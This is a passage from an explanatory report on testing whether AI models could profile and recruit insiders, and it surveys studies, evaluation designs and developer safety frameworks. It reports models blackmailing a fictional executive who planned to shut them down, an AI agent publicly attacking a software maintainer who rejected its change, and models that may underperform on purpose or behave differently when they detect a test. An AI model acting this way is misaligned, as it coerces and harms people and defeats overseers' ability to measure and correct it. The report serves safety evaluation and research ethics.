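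Other criminals do spend time building a relationship. *Tech startup founders get FBI warning about emerging crypto theft scam* (Smalley, 2026) describes fraudsters who find founders through conference and company websites, pose as European investors and negotiate with them for months. They then invite the founders to a meeting, typically in Amsterdam or Barcelona, and ask for access to cryptocurrency as proof of collateral. They use public information and slow cultivation much as a spy would, though they want money rather than a source. A model working alone could write to a founder for months, but it couldn't attend the meeting in person.

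### Models that blackmailed an invented executive

In all of these cases, a person decided to exploit somebody, but researchers have also found that a model given a different task may exploit people without being told to. The best-known experiment is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies.

In the blackmail scenario, the model manages a company's email and has the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learns from the messages that an executive named Kyle is changing the company's direction and plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair. Nobody tells the model to use this information. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model and counted how often the model threatened to expose him.

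| Model | Runs in which it blackmailed Kyle |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the original scenario, and in an adapted version they blackmailed Kyle in only 9% and 1% of runs, respectively. Instructing models not to use personal information as leverage reduced blackmail considerably but did not eliminate it.

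These figures measure the models' tendency to make threats in one set of conditions. They show little about whether the models could find leverage, because the researchers had put evidence of an affair in a short set of emails where any careful reader would notice it. They also don't show whether the threat would have worked, because Kyle was fictional and a real executive might have called the security team and had the model switched off.

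The main criticism is that the situation was contrived. Lynch and colleagues had closed off the harmless ways for the model to reach its goal, and they acknowledged that placing so much convenient information side by side might have prompted it to play along. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised research on AI scheming more generally in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers who badly wanted to find language in chimpanzees relied on striking anecdotes and weak controls.

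Anthropic replied that stress tests are supposed to be extreme because they are meant to find failures before they happen in real use, where it had seen no such blackmail. Lynch and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This makes it harder to dismiss the result as play-acting, but doesn't rule that out, because what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour, and the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real may differ in other ways too.

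Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. Training on good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to 3% when the training examples also explained the values behind the behaviour.

Models may get a perfect score partly because they recognise the scenario, which journalists around the world have described. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers suppressed some of the model's internal representations of being in a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A new version of the experiment would need an unfamiliar story, less obvious leverage and at least one honest way to resolve the situation.

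In the experiment, the insider with trusted access is also the model rather than a person. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, discusses whether counterintelligence methods might suit AI systems that do sensitive government work. It illustrates the difficulty with the case of Robert Hanssen, the FBI spy whom routine monitoring never caught.

### The agent and the software maintainer

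In February 2026, something similar happened to a real person. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. An AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to speed up part of the program. Shambaugh rejected it because the project's maintainers want a human to take responsibility for each contribution.

The agent looked into Shambaugh's past work on the project and published a blog post attacking him by name. It accused him of prejudice against AI, speculated that he felt threatened, and called him a hypocrite because he had contributed speed improvements of his own. Shambaugh said the agent was trying to bully its way into the software by damaging his reputation. The agent later posted an apology.

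AI use is documented in this case because the post and the agent's other activity were public. It is less certain how far the agent acted on its own. The person running it came forward anonymously and denied telling it to attack Shambaugh, but had given it a written personality that encouraged it to stand its ground and push back. The denial may not be reliable, since the operator had good reason to blame the agent. Even if it is true, the instructions made a confrontation more likely, so the episode isn't a clear example of unprompted behaviour.

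The attempt to coerce Shambaugh failed, because he didn't accept the change and instead made the incident public. It did have some effect on his reputation. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

This agent searched for material on someone who stood in its way, whereas the models in Anthropic's simulation came across Kyle's affair in their inbox. The agent found only weak material, a few old contributions that any visitor to the project could read. Shambaugh wondered publicly what would happen to someone if an agent could find something worse about them.

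## How could the whole process be tested without harming anyone?

Testers can't safely try to turn real employees against their employers, so they have to make part of the process artificial. They can invent the target, reuse an old case with a known outcome, ask volunteers to be the targets, or pay people to guard a secret that doesn't matter.

| Design | Ground truth | Score | Human baseline | Main flaw |
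|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people with planted facts | What the writers planted | Precision and recall, plus false alarms on files with no leverage | Trained assessors who read the same files for a fixed time | The model may only be guessing what the writers had in mind |
| Past cases cut off before the offence | What the person went on to do | How often the model picks the later spy from a group of similar people | Assessors who don't know the case | The model may remember the case |
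| Volunteers who control their own data | What volunteers privately wrote about themselves beforehand | Share of facts right, and agreement with the volunteers' ranking of their own concerns | An investigator with the same data | People with the most to hide won't volunteer |
| Role-play with a harmless secret | A log of who gave up the secret and who reported the contact | Both rates, compared with those for innocent contacts | Skilled human persuaders | Participants have little to lose |

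### What each design involves

Using invented people is the cheapest option, and testers can run thousands of files without contacting anyone. Some files should be controls that contain ordinary troubles but no leverage. Suppose a test has 50 files with one planted vulnerability each and 50 control files. A model that names a vulnerability in every file will find all 50 and would look perfect without the controls, on which it raises 50 false alarms. Both kinds of file need about the same number of minor troubles, such as a late library book or a complaint about the canteen. Otherwise the model can score well by treating any trouble as the answer.

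Testers can check whether the files show the planted vulnerabilities by asking a second group, who don't know what the writers planted, to judge the same files. If nobody in that group notices a vulnerability, the file is probably at fault, and testers should rewrite it before they mark any model wrong for missing it.

Of the four designs, only the one based on past cases involves someone who actually betrayed an employer. The model would get a file on Gregg Bergersen, the Pentagon analyst, along with files on four colleagues who never spied, and would have to pick out Bergersen's. His file would stop before he met his recruiter. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. But investigators examined Bergersen's life and not his colleagues', so testers would have to cut his file down to what an outsider could have obtained at the time.

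The colleagues are a problem too, because they are real people who have done nothing wrong and never agreed to take part. Testers could use fictional colleagues instead, but the model might then identify the spy by noticing which of the five files is real. A security agency could run the test internally on closed cases and release only the scores. That would protect everyone's privacy, but outsiders would have to trust the agency's results.

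Volunteers provide real, untidy data. They can choose which accounts and records the testers may use, remove anything they like and withdraw at any time. Ordinary people who will do this are hard to find. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) invited 4.97 million American voters to try a chatbot in a paid study, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in 1,000. A study of personal secrets would probably attract even fewer, and people with something to hide, such as a debt kept from a spouse, would be among the least likely to enroll. The people Lermen and colleagues identified were unrepresentative in a similar way, because they had openly linked their accounts to their own names.

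A volunteer also can't consent for other people. She can let testers read her posts, but her brother hasn't agreed to a search for his arrest record. Testers should therefore remove facts about relatives and colleagues before giving the model the file, even though a recruiter would sometimes use family ties.

In a role-play, each participant works for an invented firm for a week or so, receives a meaningless code word, and earns a bonus if it stays secret. Several contacts approach each participant. Most are harmless, but one is the model or a human persuader trying to get the code word. Participants can report anyone to a security desk. Without the harmless contacts, a participant who reported everyone would look vigilant.

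Testers can also use role-play to assign leverage at random. They might tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that their character owes a debt, which will take £3 from their own bonus unless somebody clears it, and put hints of the debt in the firm's fictional records. Because the debt is assigned at random, testers can tell whether it makes people more likely to give up the code word. Testers need to choose the amounts carefully. If a participant gets £5 for keeping the code word, selling it for £6 is simply profitable, while giving it up to clear a £3 debt leaves them worse off and suggests that the contact influenced them.

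The human baseline deserves as much effort as the model. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that many comparisons between people and models need more rigorous and better-described human baselines. The experiments on expert persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues are a good template for the role-play. Software randomly assigned each person to an AI or a human as they arrived, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

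### When the model already knows the case

Many books and articles describe how Aldrich Ames spied for the Soviet Union, so a model that reads about his finances in 1985 may use what it remembers about the case instead of judging from the file. Testers can check for this by showing the model part of a file and asking who it describes. They should drop the case if the model gives the right name. The check can miss some cases, because a model that can't name the person may still remember enough to favour the right file.

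Changing the names is unlikely to stop models from identifying the people in a case, since masking names did little to prevent this in Wen and Li's interviews. Testers would also have to change distinctive details, such as the job, the country or the order of events, but doing so could remove whatever made the person recruitable.

Comparing the model with people helps separate these two effects. Suppose a model judges 70% of the original cases correctly and 45% of the altered ones, while assessors who have never heard of the cases get 50% and 48%. The assessors' small drop suggests that the alterations made the cases only slightly harder, so most of the model's 25-point drop probably came from no longer being able to rely on memory.

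Unpublished cases are safer. Testers can write new ones or use closed files from an agency's archive, with web search turned off. But a case sent to a commercial model passes through the developer's servers and may not stay unpublished for long. Testers need the developer to agree not to keep the text or train on it, and they need fresh cases to use if the old ones leak.

### When the model notices the test

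Models are fairly good at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which were which. The main measure was how often a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. This ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model in each commercial family did best, so today's models may do better.

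A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested if nobody asks. Li and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit, provided that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

A recruitment test could give misleading results if the model recognizes that it is a test. A model that suspects its safety is being examined may refuse to profile Marta, the invented engineer, or do it badly on purpose, which makes it look less capable than it is. Another model may profile her readily because it can tell that she doesn't exist, when it would have refused to profile a real person. Its safeguards then look weaker than they are.

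Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely. It also cites an experiment in which adding such thoughts to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model acted covertly. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which such statements had little effect. The effect may depend on the model and the task, so testers would have to measure it for recruitment tasks.

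Reading a model's reasoning can't rule out that the model knows it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined represent tests and real use differently inside the network. After its makers trained the model in *A Model Organism* not to mention tests, it could still recognise them almost as well as before.

One possible remedy is to build tests from real conversations and have the model under test rewrite the last few replies. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, but how test-like a conversation seemed still depended on which model had written the original, so traces of the original style apparently survived. Another remedy is to alter the model's internal activity. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations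 so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The result is encouraging, but the method requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers were correcting a behavior they had trained into the model themselves.

Since neither remedy is reliable, testers should measure how often the model recognises their files as a test and publish that rate beside its score. If it recognises nearly all of them, a low score means little, because the model may be hiding its ability. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment for this reason. A high score is more informative, because a model can't easily fake an ability it lacks. If it repeatedly picks out the live grievance in files it has never seen, it has that ability whether or not it knew it was being tested.

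Simulated targets let testers run conversations that would be cruel to real people, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that such tests are only as good as the simulation. They also argue that manipulation succeeds only if a human actually changes their mind, which no simulation can establish. Testers who use simulated targets to compare versions of a model can repeat a sample of the conversations with volunteers to see whether the versions rank in the same order.

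### An uplift trial with trained assessors

None of these designs shows how much a model would help a professional recruiter. To measure that, testers could give invented files to people who assess others for a living, such as vetting officers and investigators, and let a random half of them use the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on a different subject that shows how to run such a test. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps for making a virus. Everybody had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then assigned 77 people to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. They had registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who judged success didn't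 know who had used a model.

The models made no clear difference to the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). But for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with models completed the step. The researchers had to count both steps and finished workflows to see that people with models made more progress but didn't finish more often.

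Tasks on a screen gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Recruitment also combines desk work with work that depends on something outside the computer, in this case another person, so a large uplift in reading files would be poor evidence of uplift in winning someone's trust.

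In a recruitment trial, every assessor would first judge a few files without help, so that testers could allow for differences in skill. Everyone would then learn to use the model before the random assignment. Both groups would get the same new files, search tools and time limit. For each file, they would list the facts that matter and say whether each is still current and how confident they are. They would not write a plan for approaching anybody, since the trial can measure judgement without one.

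Experts would then grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. Hiding this is difficult because models tend to write long, polished answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through fluency or length alone. A fixed form with a word limit would help with both problems. Testers should also ask the graders to guess which answers had a model's help. If they guess much better than chance, the grading wasn't really blind.

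The control group may use AI anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, points out that search engines now include AI, that participants can use chatbots after hours, and that those who know each other may swap notes. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the computers and the network, yet four people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI tools for their work. Excluding those four didn't change any conclusion. Developers may also update a model during a trial, so *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the version at the start.

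In a third condition, the model should work through the files alone. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models. A trial without this condition could understate what a recruiter would gain by leaving the work to the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends publishing scores for people alone, the model alone and the two together, with confidence intervals.

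Trained assessors are scarce, so the trial would be small, and researchers disagree about how to interpret small trials. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for a p-value below 0.005 before claiming a new causal effect, stricter than the usual 0.05. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of this kind can't rely on statistical significance and should combine numbers with observations of how people worked. The stricter threshold guards against false alarms, but a safety tester also has to avoid false reassurance. Hong's result for the core tasks was far from significant (p = 0.759), yet its confidence interval ran from a 76% reduction in the success rate to a rate 2.6 times as high. Such a trial can't show that a model is harmless, so testers should report the whole interval.

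### From 1,000 profiles to a third of a recruit

Suppose testers have a success rate for every stage and want to know how many insiders a model would recruit. The figures here are invented. The model starts with 1,000 profiles and matches 60% of them, or 600, to the right person. It finds something that looks like leverage in 30% of those, so it approaches 180 people. It wins the trust of 10% of them, or 18, and 2% of those do what it asks, which is 0.36 recruits on average.

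1,000 × 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.36 expected recruits

If each of the 180 people has a 5% chance of reporting the approach, the expected number of reports is nine, or 25 for every expected recruit. Assuming that people act independently, the model has about a 30% chance of recruiting anyone and about a one in 10,000 chance of avoiding every report. By the fourteenth approach, at least one report is more likely than not. Nine reports would probably expose the operation if they all reached one security office, but they might look like unrelated nuisances if each went to a different firm.

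The multiplication is correct only if each rate comes from people who got through the stage before. Testers are more likely to have rates from separate experiments. In one, 10% of volunteers come to trust the model, and in another, with different volunteers, 2% do what a stranger asks. Applied to the 180 people, these rates mean 18 would trust the model and 3.6 would comply, but neither experiment shows whether those who comply would be among those who trust the model.

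The estimate of 0.36 recruits comes from multiplying the two rates, which assumes that trust and compliance are independent. The number could range from zero, if nobody who would comply would also trust the model, to 3.6, if everybody who would comply would also trust it. Loneliness may make an employee more likely both to keep talking and to agree, which would raise the number, while some careful employees may keep talking only to gather evidence for the security office, which would lower it.

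The experiment by Velez and colleagues shows how large the error can be. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against some users' opinions on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Other users had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them, and this moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot's argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Multiplying the two figures predicts an effect of about 0.18 standard deviations, but the actual effect was 0.034, less than a fifth of that.

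Part of the reason is that the persuasion was much weaker in the covert group than in the open conversation. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income when it slipped the subject into another conversation, compared with 212 when it argued openly. The covert effect was small enough that it might have been an artefact, so the control groups were important. Two groups that had used the same unmodified chatbot differed by only 0.009 standard deviations. In a test of profiling, control files with no leverage similarly help show whether an apparent result is an artefact.

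Testers can run the same cases through every stage instead of multiplying the success rates of separate stages. They could write records for several hundred fictional employees and have a volunteer play each one. The model would search the records, decide whom to approach, and talk to the volunteers it had chosen. If it confused two employees at the start, that mistake would carry into the conversation. Testers could also restart some cases with a correct profile, to learn whether a failure came from bad research or a bad conversation. Their analysis should account for differences between people, as Hong and colleagues did when they estimated the effect of models across several tasks.

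Few people would reach the last stage. With 18 people there and a true success rate of 2%, testers would see no successes about 70% of the time. Zero successes out of 18 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 15%. To bring that limit down to 2%, testers would need zero successes among about 150 people, which at the rates in this example means starting with more than 8,000 profiles. Starting some volunteers at the last stage would require fewer profiles, but testers would then have to argue that those volunteers resemble the people who would have reached it through the earlier stages.

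### The experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. For some of the comments, a model first inferred the other user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. The experiment combined profiling, a false identity and tailored persuasion, much as an AI recruiter would.

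According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a counsellor for abuse victims and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) found that the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own in 43% of the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released with Reddit's permission. The AI may have posted more comments than that, since The Decoder, a technology news site, counts 1,783.

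The researchers told the moderators about the study afterwards. They said that revealing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. A university commission called the risks minimal in a reply that the moderators published.

The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks, because researchers can get consent without revealing the trick. Velez and colleagues told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, without saying what it would be about or when it would come. They then ran a covert experiment for two months, twice as long as a test of befriending a stranger over a month would take. The researchers acknowledge that the warning may have put some participants on their guard, but this modest loss of realism doesn't justify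 experimenting on people who never agreed.

US rules for research on people sometimes allow studies without consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for waiving consent. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare, the study must be impracticable without the waiver, and researchers must explain the study to participants afterwards where appropriate. These rules didn't govern the Zurich experiment, but they are a useful standard for judging it. Posing as a rape survivor in arguments with real survivors is hard to describe as minimal risk. The researchers also couldn't screen out children or people in distress, because they didn't know who the users were.

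The researchers could also have used other methods, though these would not have produced quite the same data. The forum's moderators said they are happy to help researchers who ask first, but these researchers apparently never did. OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving any unwitting users.

The experiment also harmed people who never argued with one of the accounts. Sara Gilbert, who directs a Cornell University lab that studies online communities, asked whether members could still trust that they were talking to people. A recruitment test inside a real firm could do similar damage, since employees might start to suspect every new contact, or mistake a genuine warning for another test and ignore it.

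Nobody with the power to stop the experiment did so. The university's ethics committee had called it "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules. But a spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that such advice isn't legally binding. The university later told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. The moderators, however, reported that the university had given the principal investigator a formal warning.

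Hundreds of users had argued with invented people, and the researchers eventually apologised and decided not to publish their results. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics" and doubted the quality of the study.

### Consent, debriefing and what to publish

A recruitment test needs binding approval from an ethics board and someone outside the research team who can stop the test. Before they start, volunteers should know that someone may try to mislead them, how long the study will last, which of their data the testers will use, and what the testers will never do. The prohibited actions should include making threats, contacting a volunteer's family or employer, and using a volunteer's real secrets against them.

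These limits make coercion the hardest part to test. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment in which a chatbot had a hidden motive, excluded explicit threats and illegal harms even though participants had consented and an ethics board had approved the deception. Testers can still check whether a model can identify which secret in an invented person's file would work as a threat, and whether it refuses to help use it, but they can't safely find out how a frightened person would respond.

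Choosing the volunteers involves a similar conflict. Sen and colleagues, drawing on the ethics of medical trials that deliberately infect people, advise researchers to screen participants' health, avoid choosing people because they are vulnerable, and keep payments low enough that nobody feels unable to refuse. But a recruiter would look for people who are lonely, angry or short of money. If testers exclude them, the results will probably understate the danger. Testers can use invented debts in a role-play to study the effect of debt without looking for people who are desperate for money.

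Researchers have to do more in the debriefing than tell volunteers that the contact was an AI. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), everyone the model had tried to convince went through a structured correction before leaving. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a mandatory quiz. After a recruitment test, volunteers should also be able to learn what the model concluded about them and have it deleted. Some will be embarrassed that they gave up the secret, and hearing how many others did may help.

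Long studies need to do some of this while they are still running. Velez and colleagues built a system that immediately alerted them to sensitive or unsafe conversations so they could step in. A study that fakes a friendship for a week needs at least that much supervision, because a volunteer may be very upset to learn that the new friend never existed.

Testers then have to decide what to publish. *Principles and Guidelines* argues that nobody can interpret or repeat a study without details such as the model's version, instructions and settings. But those details could also show a criminal how to build a working system. Lermen and colleagues gave only a general description of their method for unmasking people, and withheld the agent, exact instructions and tool settings.

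Testers studying recruitment could publish the protocol, the scoring rules, the model's version, the number of people at each stage and every departure from the original plan. They could withhold the instructions, the files and any messages that worked, but let an independent laboratory use them to rerun the test. Withholding this material would also keep the cases out of future models' training data. The drawback is that outsiders would have to trust the laboratory, but they could see whether it got the same numbers.

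Such material is much easier to release later than to take back. The Zurich researchers put a draft of their paper online and then withdrew public access. By then Retraction Watch had downloaded a copy, which it now links to, and 404 Media had printed the instructions given to the model for profiling users. Those instructions included the false claim that the users had given informed consent.

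## What do developers and regulators test, and where do they set limits?

The companies that build the leading models test some of the abilities a model would need to recruit insiders, and report the results in system cards or model cards released with each model. Several also have a safety framework, which sets out in advance how capable a model must be before the company takes extra precautions. The frameworks discussed here have no category for insider recruitment. Manipulation comes closest, but the companies disagree about whether it should have its own threshold.

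### Google DeepMind's threshold

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, September 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind uses that term for a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) currently defines the level. A model reaches it if, by interacting with people, the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in situations the company has identified as high-stakes. This must also result in additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

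This wording fits propaganda or mass fraud better than recruitment. If a model approaches 500 engineers and recruits only one, its influence is hard to call systematic, even if that engineer hands over the designs the recruiter wanted.

In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels, meant to catch significant harm that falls short of severe. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that might escape human control, but not manipulation. A model that made recruiting insiders noticeably easier, without causing severe harm on a large scale, would therefore not reach any level in the framework.

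If a model reached the manipulation level, Google DeepMind would have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model widely. It would also aim to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) with moderately strong security. It thinks the drawbacks of stronger security would outweigh the benefits, because manipulation does its harm slowly and society can defend itself. That is reasonable for disinformation, but less so for insider recruitment, where a manipulated employee can hand over a password the same day.

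### The tests behind the threshold

Google DeepMind also sets an "alert threshold" below the level, to give warning before a model reaches it. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the decision rests mainly on a test of efficacy, similar to but smaller than the 10,101-person study by Akbulut and colleagues. In the smaller study, 421 people in the UK talked to a model given manipulative instructions and 189 read cards, and the researchers compared changes of opinion, donations and petition signatures.

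Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards on most measures but did not clearly beat the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it used manipulative cues more often. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the alert threshold. Outside testers sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's largest effect on beliefs, compared with the cards, was an odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20% of the people who read the cards had changed their minds, that ratio would mean about 47% of those who talked to the model did. The model card puts this result below the alert threshold but doesn't give the threshold, so readers can't tell how close the model came to it. The threshold may not be a single number, because the framework allows alert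 thresholds to draw on expert opinion as well as test results. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework's April update, complains that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

The comparison with cards is a bigger problem for recruitment, because a model with an odds ratio of 3.6 against cards could perform much worse or much better than a trained officer.

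Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 14 pages on manipulation, including a section on independent testing, up from about three pages for Gemini 3 Pro. But the headings in its chapter on misuse safeguards cover only cybersecurity and weapons.

Safeguards matter here because a model may try to manipulate people even if it isn't especially good at it. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how often models try to persuade someone of something harmful when asked. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever tried on plainly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused. These results measure how often models try to persuade, not how well they do it, so they don't contradict Google DeepMind's finding about efficacy. They do mean that, for persuasion, the case for releasing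 Gemini 3 Pro rested mostly on its low efficacy score.

### How OpenAI tested persuasion, and why it stopped

OpenAI set a threshold for persuasion first, in its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, which listed persuasion as one of four risks and graded each from low to critical. A model was graded critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI's explanation mentioned getting people to disclose sensitive information, which is much closer to recruitment than Google DeepMind's wording.

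The tests covered far less than the definition. In MakeMePay, one model played a con artist and another played someone who had just received $100. OpenAI measured how often the con artist got a donation and how much of the money it took. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, got a donation more often than OpenAI's earlier models, partly by asking for only two or three dollars, as a human fraudster might. The result shows little about how a person would respond, because the target was also a language model and the money was imaginary. OpenAI also compared its models' arguments with people's replies on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. It rated GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 as "medium" for persuasion, which allowed their release.

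In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, which now covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions. It now handles persuasion through rules for its models' behavior, rules for users (including limits on political campaigning), and investigations of misuse. Through those investigations, OpenAI found the ChatGPT accounts that drafted invitations to US officials.

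When Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold five months later, Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* noted that OpenAI had just dropped its own. Their reasoning overlaps, though. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security because manipulation does harm slowly, which is close to one of OpenAI's reasons for leaving persuasion out. They disagree about whether a slow harm that society can resist still needs a threshold.

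### xAI, Anthropic and the UK government

xAI tests manipulation with a game that OpenAI devised. In MakeMeSay, as xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) explains, one model tries to get another to say a codeword without using the word itself. It loses if the other model guesses the word or hasn't said it after 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small, older xAI model, and Grok 4 had won 13%. xAI calls the test particularly simple and concludes that Grok 4.20 poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

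A word game is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a model could be bad at steering a chatbot towards a codeword and still be good at befriending a lonely employee. xAI is mainly worried about large disinformation campaigns, so it had no particular reason to test for anything like recruitment.

xAI's refusal tests may be more relevant. They include requests for help with social engineering attacks, according to the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). In chat, Grok 4.20 complied with almost none of the harmful requests, but when xAI gave it malicious tasks to carry out as an agent, such as fraud and harassment, the violation rate was 30%. The agent result matters more here because someone who wanted to approach thousands of employees would use an agent.

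Anthropic recognised in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of these frameworks, that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include. It has also published research on persuasion, including a 2024 study by its staff that found Claude 3 Opus wrote arguments about as persuasive as people's. The system cards for its 2025 models deal more with propensity and safeguards, such as whether a model helps with scams or surveillance. Anthropic's blackmail experiment is the only test discussed here by any of these developers in which a model could use someone's secret against them, but the researchers gave the model the secret.

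The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has studied persuasion at a larger scale than any of the companies. Its staff helped run the trial in which 76,977 people discussed politics with 19 models. The trial measured people's opinions, not whether they would do anything a recruiter might ask. The institute has also studied how people use AI for emotional support, which is relevant to how a model might win trust. It is not a regulator, so it can't set limits or block a release.

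### What the EU requires

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has refused to sign.

Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory to that chapter has to assess for its most capable models, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code defines it as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It singles out long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Signatories have to evaluate their models for this risk and define measurable tiers of it, including at least one that the model has not reached. They report to the EU's AI Office, though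 the public may see only a summary. OpenAI therefore still has to set some limit for manipulation in Europe, even though its own framework no longer includes one.

Much of this describes recruitment well, especially the personalised targeting and the influence that the target doesn't notice. But the code covers large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, which leaves out Marta, the invented engineer, so a company could follow it carefully and never test whether its model could recruit her.

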